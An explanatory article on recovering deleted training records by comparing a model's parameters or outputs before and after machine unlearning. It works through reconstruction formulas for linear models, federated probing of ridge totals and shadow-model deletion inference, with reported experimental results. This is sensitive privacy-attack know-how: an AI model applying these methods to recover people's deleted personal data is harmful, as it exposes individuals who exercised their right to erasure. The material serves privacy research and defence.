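# Whether deleted training data can be recovered by comparing a model before and after deletion

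## What does it mean to delete a record from a trained model, and what is a stale model?

A trained machine learning model is a set of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit a collection of examples, or records. When the records describe people, some of those people may later ask the model's owner to delete theirs, and laws in the European Union and California give them the right to do so. Deleting a record from the stored dataset is easy, but its influence on the model remains until the owner changes the model as well. *Machine unlearning* means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had not been in its training data.

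Unlearning creates two versions of a model, one from before the deletion and one from after. Anyone who kept the earlier version can compare the two, and the difference between them is roughly the effect of the deleted record. Researchers have used this comparison to identify which record was deleted and, in some cases, to reconstruct its content.

### What training does with a record

The numbers inside a model are its *parameters*. A model that predicts house prices may have a dozen, while a language model has billions. *Training* is the search for parameter values that bring the model's outputs close to the right answers in the examples. The *loss* measures how far the outputs are from those answers, so lower is better. The *gradient* gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step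 in the direction opposite the gradient.

A simple example is a model with one parameter, w, that multiplies its input by w to make a prediction. One training record has the input 2 and the right answer 10. When w is 3, the prediction is 6, which is 4 too low, and the squared error, a common choice of loss, is 16. The gradient is −16 (twice the error of −4, times the input of 2), so the loss falls as w grows. Subtracting 0.05 times the gradient from w raises w to 3.8, which raises the prediction to 7.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76.

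The record's own input, 2, is a factor in that gradient. Each record's gradient depends on its contents, which is why parameters can carry information about individual records. By the end of training, the gradients of all the records roughly cancel. Removing one record upsets this balance, so the parameters settle at slightly different values. The attack in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) relies on this balance. When training ends, the combined gradient of the records that stay is the opposite of the gradient of the record to be deleted.

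### Exact and approximate unlearning

The surest way to unlearn a record is to discard the model and train a new one on the *retained records*, those nobody asked to remove. This retrained model is the target for other unlearning methods. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) sorts these other methods into exact and approximate ones.

*Exact unlearning* produces the model that retraining without the record would produce. Training usually involves chance (a random starting point, a random order of examples), so two runs on the same data can end with different parameters. Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, therefore require the model after deletion to have the same probability distribution as one retrained without the record, rather than match any particular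 run.

Exact unlearning can be done without retraining on all the data. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme called SISA, in which the owner splits the data into separate parts, trains a smaller model on each part and averages their predictions. To delete a record, the owner retrains only the model whose part contained it. With twenty equal parts, that means retraining on about a twentieth of the data.

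*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the existing model's parameters to bring them close to the values that retraining without the record would have produced. One common method reverses training on the unwanted record, so that each step raises the loss on it. Approximate unlearning takes little compute, but one has to test how close it comes to retraining. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on recovering text after unlearning, describes full retraining as impractical for large language models and mainstream deployments as relying on approximate methods.

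Whichever route the owner takes, the result is the *updated model*, the version that answers the deletion request.

### Stale models and the people who hold them

A *stale model* is the version that the owner trained on data including the deleted record, and that someone still has after the deletion. The model itself is unchanged and is stale only because a newer version has replaced it.

Open-weight models are the clearest case. A developer who publishes a model's parameters (its weights) for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. After a deletion, every earlier download is a stale model, and once the developer releases the updated model, anyone who kept an earlier copy can compare the two.

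Companies that run a model on their own servers often keep old versions so that engineers can undo a bad update and auditors can see what an update did. *TRACE* also cites debugging and staged release as reasons, and notes that engineers, platform operators and auditors may all have legitimate access to both the old and new versions.

Federated learning spreads the copies more widely. Many participants train on data that never leaves their own machines, and a server merges their updates into one shared model and sends each new version to everyone. If one participant has a record unlearned and no other update enters the shared model between two versions, the difference between those versions mainly reflects that deletion. Every other participant who received both versions can then study that difference for information about a record that was never shared with them.

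An ordinary user who queried the old model and saved the answers also holds a partial stale model, even if the provider has since destroyed the original. Chen and colleagues base their attack on this possibility, and note that the user can also detect an update when the answer to a repeated query changes. However, saved answers cover only the questions the user thought to ask. The attack requires querying both versions about the suspected record, so someone who becomes curious about Alice only after the old model is gone can't carry it out.

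*Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) treats users who request deletions as potential attackers, on the grounds that they typically have access to the model before and after their request and can use both versions to learn about people whose records remain in the training data.

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) disputes the assumption that attackers will get both versions of a model. It argues that compliance normally requires an instant overwrite, in which the old model goes offline as soon as the new one is in place, so the two can't be compared. That may well be true of a careful provider's own servers, and it would stop an attacker who had saved nothing from the old model before the overwrite. But an overwrite doesn't remove weights that people have already downloaded or answers that users have saved. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim in *TRACE* that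 keeping several snapshots is common practice, although *TRACE* supports that claim with scenarios rather than a count of providers. It is hard to say how many stale models still exist.

### A sum with one person missing

The comparison is easiest to see in an example without machine learning. Suppose a club publishes the total its members have given to charity, which is 500. Alice leaves and asks the club to take her figure out. The club adds up everyone else's gifts from scratch and publishes the new total, 430, so anyone who has seen both totals can subtract one from the other and learn that Alice gave 70.

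Working out her gift requires both totals. The new total is exactly what the club would have published had she never joined. The old total isn't enough by itself either, since she could have given anything from nothing to the full 500.

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) use an exact sum in the same way in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* and call this a "differencing attack". In a version by Gao and colleagues, each record is a list of numbers, and an attacker can extract the sum of all the lists from the model, perhaps after many queries. Subtracting the later sum from the earlier one, entry by entry, then gives the complete deleted record.

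The arithmetic works because the totals are exact and Alice is the only person who left between them. If Bob had left on the same day, the drop would show only what the two of them gave together. A trained model's parameters, however, are not plain sums of the records, and they can change between versions for reasons unrelated to Alice. Most of the technical work on these attacks goes into recovering something like the 70 from the *model difference*, the gap between the two versions in their parameters or outputs.

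### Residue and difference

Recovering deleted data from a model does not always mean that the deletion failed, though people tend to assume it does. Some deletions do fail. Approximate unlearning starts from parameters that the record helped to shape, so it may leave traces of the record behind. We can detect this failure, which we call *residue*, using only the updated model, with no older version to compare.

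*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study presented in Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* in November 2026, applied several approximate unlearning methods to a small language model. The methods scored well on a standard measure of forgetting, but under adversarial questioning the model still revealed the targeted facts nearly as often as a model without any unlearning.

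Alice's 70 was exposed in a different way. The club's second total no longer included it, but comparing the two totals still revealed it. We call this failure *difference*. Bertran and colleagues showed that it happens with real models. They retrained in full after each deletion to rule out imperfect unlearning as an explanation, and still recovered deleted records from pairs of simple linear models. A single model of this kind revealed very little. When they tried *membership inference* on one, which means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data, they did hardly better than guessing.

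Better unlearning leaves less of the deleted data in the model, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the difference between the model before and after deletion. If the club deletes Alice's record perfectly from its sum, the old and new totals differ by exactly her contribution. Ignoring her request would leave the totals the same, but it would also leave all of her data in place. The only way to avoid both problems is to use a calculation in which no single person has much influence from the start.

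The results for language models are less clear-cut. In the experiments of *TRACE*, retraining from scratch made deleted texts much harder to recover from the before and after models than approximate unlearning did, though a small fraction could still be recovered word for word. This may be because approximate unlearning concentrates its changes on the deleted text, while retraining changes much else too. A poor deletion can therefore leave traces of the text in the new model and also make the text easier to recover by comparing the two models.

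### What an attacker wants, and what an attacker can see

In security, an "attacker" is anyone, including an employee, who tries to learn something from the models that they were not meant to learn. The least an attacker can learn is that some deletion took place. Gao and colleagues accept this leak and compare it to a redacted document, where a reader can tell that someone removed words but not which ones.

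*Deletion inference*, which is more serious, means deciding whether a given record is the one that the owner deleted. Gao and colleagues define it as a game in which the attacker receives two records, knows that the owner has deleted one of them, and must identify which. Random guessing wins half the time, so an attack has to do clearly better than that. Chen and colleagues give their attacker a single record and ask whether it was in the stale model's training data but not in the updated model's. A yes can be harmful. If a hospital trained the model on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a woman's record was in the training data also learns her diagnosis.

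Deletion inference requires the attacker to already have a candidate record. *Reconstruction* means producing some or all of the deleted record's content without having had it beforehand. Partial reconstruction usually targets the *label*, the answer that comes with a training example, such as the diagnosis attached to a scan. Gao and colleagues describe two ways to recover it. Removing an example tends to make the updated model slightly less likely to output that example's label, so a general drop in a label's probability suggests that the deleted example had that label, at least when the dataset is not too large. Alternatively, an attacker who knows everything about Alice except the label can use that knowledge to infer it.

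Full reconstruction also recovers the record's content, such as the image, the sentence or the row of personal details. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the American standards institute, lists data reconstruction and membership inference separately, but the two aims are related. Gao and colleagues prove that a reconstruction attack can also be used for deletion inference, since someone who has rebuilt the record can recognise it among others. Chen and colleagues object that a rebuilt picture that merely resembles the original does not settle whether one particular photograph was in the data, and that it is unclear how best to measure the likeness. The claim that an attack recovered an image can therefore mean quite different things, depending on how exact the reconstruction is.

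How much an attacker can recover also depends on their access to the model. *White-box access* means seeing its parameters. People with downloaded weights, staff with stored copies, and participants in federated learning all have this access. *Black-box access* means seeing only the model's answers to queries, which vary in detail. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, may return a probability for every category or only the name of the most likely one. If a deletion lowers the probability of "benign" for a scan from 0.91 to 0.86, a user who sees probabilities can see the change, but one who sees only labels gets "benign" both times. For language models, the corresponding detail is the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

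Studies also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes an attacker who gets probabilities from both versions of the model and has a separate dataset to experiment with, but doesn't know how the models work inside or which unlearning method the owner used. Bertran and colleagues give their attacker both sets of parameters and a sample of public records from the same population as the private training data, but none of the private data itself.

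A person may have different access to the two versions. Someone who downloaded the old weights but can use the new model only through a website can ask both the same questions and compare the answers. They cannot subtract one set of parameters from the other.

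## How can a deleted record be calculated from two linear models?

A linear model predicts by multiplying each feature of a record by a weight and adding up the results. Anyone with the weights from before and after a deletion can recover the deleted record by subtracting one set from the other, then applying a matrix multiplication and a division to the difference. Bertran and colleagues developed this into an attack. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traces the underlying formula to the 1970s. Statisticians use the formula to find data points that have an unusually strong effect on a fitted line.

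### Subtracting one fit from the other

The usual way to fit a linear model is *least squares*, which picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. Let x be the list of a record's features, y the record's correct answer and β the list of weights. The model's prediction is xᵀβ, the sum of each feature times its weight. Most linear models also have an *intercept*, a constant added to every prediction. We can treat it as the weight on an extra feature that equals 1 in every record.

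A least-squares fit depends on the training data only through two sets of totals. The first is a grid of numbers, C = XᵀX, where X is the table of all the records' features. For each pair of features, C holds the product of the two, summed over all the records. The second is a list, b = Xᵀy, which holds the sum of each feature's products with the right answers. The stale model's weights, β⁺, satisfy

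Cβ⁺ = b.

This is the balance of gradients at the end of training, written for least squares. Deleting a record takes its share out of both totals. Its share of C is xxᵀ, the grid of products of its own features, and its share of b is yx. The updated model's weights, β⁻, therefore satisfy

(C − xxᵀ)β⁻ = b − yx,

which rearranges to Cβ⁻ = b − yx + (xᵀβ⁻)x. Subtracting this from the first equation cancels b and leaves

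C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻)x.

The bracket on the right is a single number called the *residual*, which is the gap between the deleted record's correct answer and the updated model's prediction for it. Multiplying the model difference by C therefore gives a multiple of the deleted record's features.

The same holds for *ridge regression*, a common variant that keeps the weights small by adding a penalty of λ times the sum of their squares. The only change is an added λ in each diagonal entry of C.

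### A worked example

For example, suppose a model's owner has four records with one feature each, written as (feature, answer): (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 7). Least squares with an intercept gives the line y = −0.8 + 2.2x, so β⁺ = (−0.8, 2.2). The owner then deletes (3, 7) and retrains. The other three records lie on the line y = x, so β⁻ = (0, 1), and the model difference β⁺ − β⁻ is (−0.8, 1.2).

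Suppose for now that the attacker knows C. Its entries are the number of records (4), the sum of the features (6, which appears twice) and the sum of their squares (14), so C = [[4, 6], [6, 14]]. Multiplying it by the difference gives

4 × (−0.8) + 6 × 1.2 = 4 and 6 × (−0.8) + 14 × 1.2 = 12.

The result, (4, 12), is the residual times (1, x). The first entry is the residual, 4, and dividing the second entry by the first gives x = 12/4 = 3. The updated model predicts 3 at x = 3, and adding the residual gives y = 3 + 4 = 7, so the deleted record is (3, 7).

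Bertran and colleagues give a slightly different formula for the change in weights, which divides by 1 + xᵀC⁻¹x. That division is correct only if C excludes the deleted record, but they define C over all the records. An attacker using their formula would still recover x correctly, because any common factor cancels when dividing 12 by 4, but would get the wrong y. In the example, the extra factor is 1.7, so the attacker would calculate a residual of 6.8 and conclude that y was 9.8.

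### A record that leaves no difference

Suppose the fourth record had been (3, 3) instead. All four records would lie on y = x, and the fit would be (0, 1) both before and after the deletion. The difference between the fits would be zero, so C times the difference would also be zero, and the attacker would have to divide zero by zero. An attacker who knew that the owner had deleted exactly one record could still work out that it lay on the line, but not where, because any point on the line would have produced the same two models.

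A record that lies almost on the line can be recovered in principle, but the attacker needs more digits of the weights as the residual gets smaller. If the fourth record were (3, 3.01), the stale weights would be (−0.002, 1.003), and the calculation would still return 3 and 3.01. But if the owner published the weights to two decimal places, the two models would look identical.

Fitting a record closely only partly limits how much a model reveals about it, because the effect of deletion also depends on the record's *leverage*, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when its features are unusual. A record with high leverage pulls the line towards itself and so shrinks its own residual. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) derives how residual and leverage together determine the change in prediction. In the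 example, the deleted record (3, 7) has a leverage of 0.7, and the stale model, which predicts 5.8 there, misses its answer by only 1.2. Deleting the record moves the prediction by 1.2 × 0.7/0.3 = 2.8, down to 3. Polat and colleagues also compared two ways of fitting a model to data on crystals. The method whose retrained models predicted the deleted records more accurately also showed the larger change in prediction for more than half of the deletion requests.

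The derivation has a complication for ridge regression when the model's owner averages the loss over the records instead of summing it. Removing a record then changes the weight of the penalty relative to the data, which shifts the parameters slightly even when the residual is zero. This shift makes the reconstruction slightly less accurate.

### Replacing the private totals with public data

An outside attacker will rarely know C, because it is a total over private records. Bertran and colleagues' attacker estimates it by computing the same grid of products on the sample of public records. This works because each entry in C is a sum over many people. Dividing an entry by the number of records gives an average, such as the average of age times hours worked, and two large samples from one population have nearly the same averages. For least squares, the attacker needs the public records' features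 but not their answers.

The public sample will usually differ in size from the private one, so its totals will be too large or too small by some factor. This factor multiplies every entry of the result equally. The attacker knows that the entry for the intercept should be 1, so dividing the result by that entry corrects the scale and also removes the unknown residual. Without an intercept, or another feature whose value the attacker knows, the method would give only the proportions between the features.

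In the worked example, suppose the attacker has four public records with the features 0, 1, 2 and 4. The estimate of C is then [[4, 7], [7, 21]]. Multiplying it by the difference gives (5.2, 19.6), so the attacker gets x ≈ 3.8 instead of 3. Four records is a tiny sample, and the whole error arises because one public record has the feature 4 where the private data had 3. The error in the answer y is larger. With a residual of 5.2, the attacker would estimate y at about 9.0 instead of 7. The estimate of y also depends on the overall scale of C, so the attacker has to know roughly how many private records there were.

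A large training set does not by itself hide a deleted record. Each record has less influence on the weights, so the difference between the two models is smaller, but C grows with the number of records, and multiplying the difference by C cancels this reduction. The accuracy of the reconstruction then depends mostly on how well the public sample matches the private one and on how many digits of the weights the attacker can see.

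### Models on top of a fixed embedding

Many practical models are linear only in their last step. An *embedding* turns the input, such as an image, into a list of numbers, and a linear model computes the output from that list. The embedding is often a large network that someone else trained, and the model's owner trains only the final layer. Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* that retraining only the last layer of a deep network is often enough, which reduces the problem to a linear one.

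If the embedding is public and doesn't change after the deletion, the attack needs one more step. The attacker embeds the public records, estimates C from the results and recovers the deleted record's embedding as before. They then search for an input whose embedding is closest to the recovered one. How well this works depends on what information about the input the embedding keeps. For example, if the embedding squared a number, the attacker would recover 9 but couldn't tell whether the record was 3 or −3.

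Bertran and colleagues test this with *random Fourier features*, which are computed by passing the input through thousands of cosine waves with randomly chosen frequencies. A linear model trained on these features can fit curved patterns. The waves don't depend on the training data, so deleting a record doesn't change them.

### Other losses

Least squares has an exact formula for the weights, but most classifiers use other losses, for which training must search for the minimum step by step. Bertran and colleagues handle these losses with *Newton's method*, which estimates how far away a minimum is from the slope and curvature at the current point.

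If g is the gradient of the deleted record's loss at the stale weights, the gradients of the n retained records there add up to −g, because training ended in balance. Retraining moves the weights to a point where the retained gradients add up to zero by themselves. To estimate that move, Newton's method uses the *Hessian*, H, a grid that gives the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. With H averaged over the retained records, the estimate is

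β⁻ ≈ β⁺ + H⁻¹g/n, or, rearranged, nH(β⁺ − β⁻) ≈ −g.

The Hessian H replaces C, and the calculation gives the gradient of the deleted record. As with C, the attacker estimates H from public records.

Newton's method approximates the loss as quadratic. The squared loss is already quadratic, so the step is exact, as Izzo and colleagues note. The worked example confirms this. Without the deleted record, the grid of totals is [[3, 3], [3, 5]], and multiplying it by the difference (−0.8, 1.2) gives (1.2, 3.6). The ratio of the second entry to the first is again 3. The first entry is now the stale model's residual, 7 − 5.8 = 1.2, which agrees with the version of the formula that Nickl and colleagues prove.

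For *logistic regression*, the standard linear model for yes-or-no questions, the gradient of a record is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability of a yes and y is 1 or 0. This is again a single number times the features, so dividing by the intercept's entry still recovers x. The difference p − y corresponds to the residual. It is never exactly zero, but it is only 0.001 for a record that the model classifies correctly with 99.9% confidence, and the approximation error can easily obscure a gradient that small.

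### Finding the label

A classifier with more than two categories has a separate set of weights and a separate intercept, or *bias*, for each category. It uses these to compute a score for each category, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for such models, the gradient for each bias is the predicted probability of that category, minus 1 if the category is correct. The gradient is therefore negative for the correct category and positive for all the others.

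Suppose a deleted photograph was labeled cat, and a model gives it probabilities of 0.2 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for horse. The bias gradients are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, so the only negative gradient identifies the label. *iDLG* (2020) used this rule to read labels from the gradients that participants share in federated learning. The rule never fails there because the attacker has the true gradient. After a deletion the attacker has only an estimate, so Bertran and colleagues pick the category with the lowest value.

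The features, x, can be calculated from the same gradients. For each category, the gradient of the weights is the bias gradient times x, so the cat weights in this example have a gradient of −0.8x. Dividing by −0.8 gives x. With deep networks, attackers can't calculate the input directly from the estimated gradient, so they have to search for an input that would produce that gradient.

### How well it works on real data

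In their experiments, Bertran and colleagues split each dataset into a private half for training and a public half for the attacker. For each private record, they retrained the model in full without that record and then tried to reconstruct it. They tuned the penalty λ once on the private data and kept it fixed when they retrained. The attacker did not know λ and assumed it was zero.

They measured success by *cosine similarity*, which compares the pattern of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. A value of 1 means that one list is a positive multiple of the other. They compared the attack with two simpler guesses, the average of all the public records and the public record on which the two models' predictions differed most, which they call MaxDiff.

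The tabular data came from the 2018 American Community Survey for New York, California and Texas. Reconstructions from ridge regression models that predicted income were almost perfect in all three states, both with the original features and with random Fourier features. The models had not memorised anyone, and those using the original features explained only about 28% to 31% of the variation in income. A poor fit probably helps the attacker here, because it leaves most people with a sizeable residual.

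Classifiers that predicted whether a person's income was high or low were harder to attack, because the Newton step is only approximate for them. With the original features, the attack still beat both baselines for logistic regression and for *support vector machines*, classifiers that fit a boundary with a clear margin on either side. With random Fourier features, it beat both baselines for logistic regression, but Bertran and colleagues describe it only as competitive with MaxDiff for support vector machines. That is a weak result, because MaxDiff picks out some other person's record.

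They attribute the imperfect reconstructions to approximation error. The loss they used for support vector machines may be another reason. It is zero for any record on the correct side of the boundary and beyond the margin, so such a record has zero gradient and deleting it hardly changes the model. These records are like the record (3, 3) in the example. A more flexible model, such as one with random features, may put more records on the correct side and beyond the margin.

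The image tests used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), each with ten categories. Bertran and colleagues attacked three kinds of model on each: a linear classifier on the raw pixels, ridge regression on 4,096 random Fourier features, and a cross-entropy classifier on the same features. The attack came closer to the deleted images than either baseline in every case, and its lead was largest on CIFAR10. The sample reconstructions look like the specific deleted photographs, even though the CIFAR10 models were poor classifiers, with accuracies between 39.5% and 50.4%. The attack also beat both baselines in further tests with no penalty on the weights.

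These results are curves of cosine similarity rather than a single success rate, and an estimate with high similarity can still have a sizeable error. In the worked example, the rough estimate of 3.8 has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true record, if we count the intercept as a feature. The measure is more demanding for images with hundreds or thousands of pixels, and comparing the attack with the baselines helps avoid crediting it for what all digits or all coats have in common. But an "almost perfect" result on census data does not necessarily mean that the attacker has someone's exact age.

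### What a single model gives away

Bertran and colleagues used a leading membership inference method, the likelihood ratio attack, to test whether an attacker with a single model trained on the census data could tell if a person's record was in the training set. The attack did hardly better than guessing. For this attack, the attacker trains *shadow models*, which imitate the target, to learn how such a model behaves on records it has and hasn't seen. The researchers trained the target on 40% of the data and 64 shadow models on another 40%, and kept the last 20% as records that neither had used. With a second model, the attacker could reconstruct most of a person's record.

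A single linear model protects its training records only when it has few weights and many records. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, studied linear regression with more weights than training records. Their attacker saw a person's features and the model's prediction, but not the right answer. They proved that, for data with a bell-curve distribution, the best possible attack makes almost no errors when the weights far outnumber the records. Such a model reproduces its training answers exactly, while its predictions for everyone else shrink towards zero, so a prediction far from zero indicates that the person was in the training data. Adding a ridge penalty made these models more vulnerable.

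An attacker with one model can also do better by knowing more about the data. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) assumes the attacker has every training record except one. For linear and logistic regression with an intercept, the paper gives an exact formula for the missing record that works whether or not the model overfits.

In the worked example, the deleted record can be calculated from just the stale line, −0.8 + 2.2x, and the three retained records. The line's errors on those records (prediction minus answer) are −0.8, 0.4 and 1.6, which add up to 1.2. Multiplying each error by its record's feature and adding the results gives 3.6. The deleted record must bring both totals to zero, so its error is −1.2 and its feature is 3.6/1.2 = 3. The line predicts 5.8 at that feature, which is 1.2 too low, so the deleted record's answer is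 7.

Balle and colleagues call their attacker unrealistic, which is fair for an outsider, but a model's owner does have all of the retained records. If the owner erases a record from the dataset but keeps the stale model, anyone on the staff with access to both can calculate the erased record without the updated model. An outsider uses the updated model in place of the retained records.

### Measuring the totals instead of estimating them

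A September 2026 follow-up, *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (Quan and Montana, 2026), removes the need for public data. It studies a federated system in which participants send totals like C and b to a server. The server adds them up, fits a ridge classifier on top of a fixed embedding, and sends the new weights to everyone after each change. Deletion is exact because the server subtracts the deleted record's contribution from the totals.

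The attacker is a participant who submits changes and observes how the weights move. Adding a known amount q to b while leaving C alone moves the weights by C⁻¹q. In the worked example, adding 1 to the first entry of b would move the weights by (0.7, −0.3), and adding 1 to the second would move them by (−0.3, 0.2). These two movements are the columns of C⁻¹, which the attacker inverts to get C. The attacker does this once before the deletion and once after. Subtracting the later C from the earlier one leaves the deleted record's contribution, and the unknown λ cancels out.

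Quan and Montana prove that the attack needs enough varied responses to cover every dimension of the embedding. With 512 dimensions and ten categories, the minimum is 52 responses. In their tests with random probes on MNIST and CIFAR10, the attack always failed with 51 responses and always succeeded with 52. The server could easily spot these artificial probes by their size, so the researchers also built changes from the attacker's own images. With 104 responses before the deletion and 104 after, the attacker recovered the label of all 500 deleted images from each dataset, along with nearly exact embeddings. An attacker can also reverse the deletion by sending the recovered totals back to the server.

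Those results relied on weights with about 16 significant digits. When the server rounded them to about seven, a common format, the attack with the attacker's own images found only 49 of the 500 labels on MNIST, which is no better than chance, and 183 on CIFAR10. The rounding did not change any of the 10,000 test predictions. One record contributes so little to the totals that a small error in each total can be larger than that contribution. With the artificial probes, the attack still recovered 92 of 100 labels on MNIST and all 100 on CIFAR10 despite the rounding.

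The attack also works only if the server accepts duplicate submissions, no other participant changes anything while the attacker takes the measurements, and, as with the club's totals, only one deletion happens between the two sets of measurements.

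## Can someone who sees only a model's outputs tell which record was deleted?

Someone who sees only a model's outputs can often tell whether a record was deleted, if they already have that record to check. They run it through the model from before the deletion and the model from after it, then compare the outputs. A model usually fits its training records better than other data, so its prediction for a deleted record tends to get worse after the deletion. In a classifier, the *confidence*, or the probability the model gives to the correct label, tends to drop.

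Gao and colleagues prove that if training reaches the lowest possible loss, deleting a record raises that record's loss by at least as much as the losses of the retained records fall in total. The updated model has the lowest possible total loss on the retained records, so that total can't be higher than under the stale model. But the stale model has the lowest possible total loss on all the records, including the deleted one, so the overall total can't be lower under the updated model. The deleted record's loss must therefore rise enough to offset any fall in the others. In the earlier example with the records (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 7), deleting (3, 7) reduces the total squared error of the other three from 3.36 to 0 and raises its own from 1.44 to 16.

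The proof doesn't cover most neural networks. Their training usually stops short of the lowest possible loss, and retraining from a new random starting point slightly changes the model's outputs for every record. The attacker has to distinguish the effect of the deletion from this variation.

### Learning the pattern from shadow models

Chen and colleagues published the first attack of this kind on unlearning in 2020. They trained a second classifier, the *attack model*, to recognise the pair of answers that a deleted record produces, rather than writing a rule for how large a drop should count. Training this classifier requires many examples of records whose status the attacker knows. The attacker can't get these from the target model, so they make them with shadow models.

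The attacker starts with a dataset that resembles the owner's, sets a fifth of it aside, and trains a shadow model on records from the rest. They delete one record, retrain the shadow model without it, and query both versions about that record. The two answers become an example of a deletion. They also query both versions about one of the set-aside records, which gives an example of a record that neither version was trained on. After many rounds, the attacker trains the attack model on these examples and applies it to answers from the real pair of models.

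In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained 20 shadow models on 5,000 records each and made 100 deletions per model, which required 2,000 retrainings. But in a test on census data, using more than five shadow models hardly improved the attack, and the number of deletions per model made almost no difference.

They also tried five ways of turning the two answers into input for the attack model. Suppose the stale model gives a record probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for three categories, and the updated model gives 0.15, 0.6 and 0.25. The attacker can put the six numbers side by side, or subtract the second answer from the first to get −0.05, 0.1 and −0.05. With either method, the attacker can first sort the categories from most to least likely according to the stale model, which changes the order of the differences to 0.1, −0.05 and −0.05. The first number then always describes the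 stale model's top category, so the attack model doesn't have to learn the same pattern separately for each category. The fifth option uses only the Euclidean distance between the two answers, here about 0.12.

Sorting helped. Subtracting worked better than keeping both answers on models that do about as well on new data as on their training records. It worked less well on *overfitted* models, which do much better on their training records. High confidence from such a model already suggests that a record was in the training data, and subtraction discards that clue.

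Chen and colleagues scored the attack by its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a random deleted record above a random record that the owner never used. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. The table compares their attack with ordinary membership inference on the stale model alone. The owner retrained the model in full after each deletion. "Adult" is a set of census records for predicting income, and "Insta-NY" describes places in New York by when Instagram users checked in there.

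| Data and model | Training accuracy minus test accuracy | AUC with both models | AUC with one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | 0.019 | 0.882 | 0.497 |
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 0.069 | 0.983 | 0.490 |
| MNIST, small image network | 0.003 | 0.511 | 0.496 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.004 | 0.506 | 0.503 |
| Insta-NY, neural network | 0.255 | 0.619 | 0.553 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet50 | 0.383 | 0.719 | 0.548 |
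| CIFAR10, DenseNet | 0.465 | 0.881 | 0.630 |

The attack is best known for the results in the first two rows, where someone with only the stale model could do no better than guess and the deletion itself exposed the record. Chen and colleagues concluded that the attack's success is relatively independent of overfitting. That holds for the decision trees and the logistic regression on Insta-NY, but their neural network results suggest the opposite. The attack was close to guessing on networks that generalised well and got stronger as the gap between training and test accuracy grew. The DenseNet on which it scored 0.881 classified 94% of its training images correctly but only 48% of new images.

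Decision trees may be so exposed because of how they compute probabilities. A tree sorts each record into a group, called a leaf, and outputs the proportion of each class among the training records in that leaf. If 30 of the 40 people in a leaf have high incomes, the tree gives everyone in that leaf a 30/40, or 0.75, probability of having a high income. Deleting one of the 30 changes this to 29/39, or about 0.744, while the other leaves can stay unchanged. In that case, an attacker can use any change in the probabilities to identify the deleted person's leaf. Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, that deleting a record can change the tree's branches, and both effects probably contribute.

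The attacker's data doesn't have to come from the same source as the owner's. With decision trees, shadow models trained on New York check-ins gave an AUC of 0.931 against a model trained on Los Angeles check-ins, and 0.944 against one trained on New York check-ins. The attack was weaker when other deletions happened between the attacker's two queries. It was also weaker when the owner used SISA, because averaging several models dilutes each record's effect.

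### Simple rules for picking the deleted record

Gao and colleagues complained that it is hard to tell why a trained attack model works or how to stop it. Their own attacks are rules that need no training. In the deletion inference game, one rule picks whichever of the two records had the larger rise in loss, which requires the labels. The other picks the record whose output changed more in either direction, which works without labels.

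Each model was tested in 1,000 games, with a full retraining every time. On two small datasets with numerical answers, Boston house prices and the progression of diabetes, the loss rule found the deleted record 99.8% of the time for linear regression. For small neural networks, it succeeded 80.4% of the time on house prices and 72.2% on diabetes. The output rule, which doesn't use the labels, still found the deleted record in over 99% of games for linear regression.

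Results were less predictable for classifiers. Against logistic regression, the loss rule won from 69.1% of games on breast tumours to 88.3% on iris flowers. Against neural networks, it won from 54.2% on wines, barely better than chance, to 92.9% on irises. The labels mattered more here, and without them the win rate on irises fell from 92.9% to 55.5%.

The attacker won every game against decision trees on all six datasets. This makes sense for numerical answers. A tree that keeps splitting until each leaf holds one record reproduces every retained answer exactly, both before and after the deletion, so only the deleted record's prediction changes. The perfect scores on classification are harder to explain. Such a tree would usually still assign a deleted iris to the right species with full confidence, so its prediction wouldn't change and the attacker would have to guess.

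In a harder test, Gao and colleagues trained image networks on 15,000 to 29,540 pictures from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, deleted 100 pictures at once and compared each with 100 retained ones. Their rules identified most of the deletions and did better than a standard membership inference attack that judged whether each picture was still in the updated model's training data, even though that attack needs shadow models.

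These win rates aren't comparable with the AUCs of Chen and colleagues. The player in this game must tell a deleted record from a retained one, whereas Chen and colleagues compare a deleted record with one that was never in the data. The player also knows that exactly one of the two records was deleted. A real attacker who wants to know whether Alice asked for deletion has only her record, and must decide how large a change indicates that it was deleted.

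### Recovering information without the full record

All of these attacks only confirm or reject a record that the attacker already has. Reconstruction doesn't require the attacker to start with a record. In intermediate cases, the attacker has part of the record and works out the rest.

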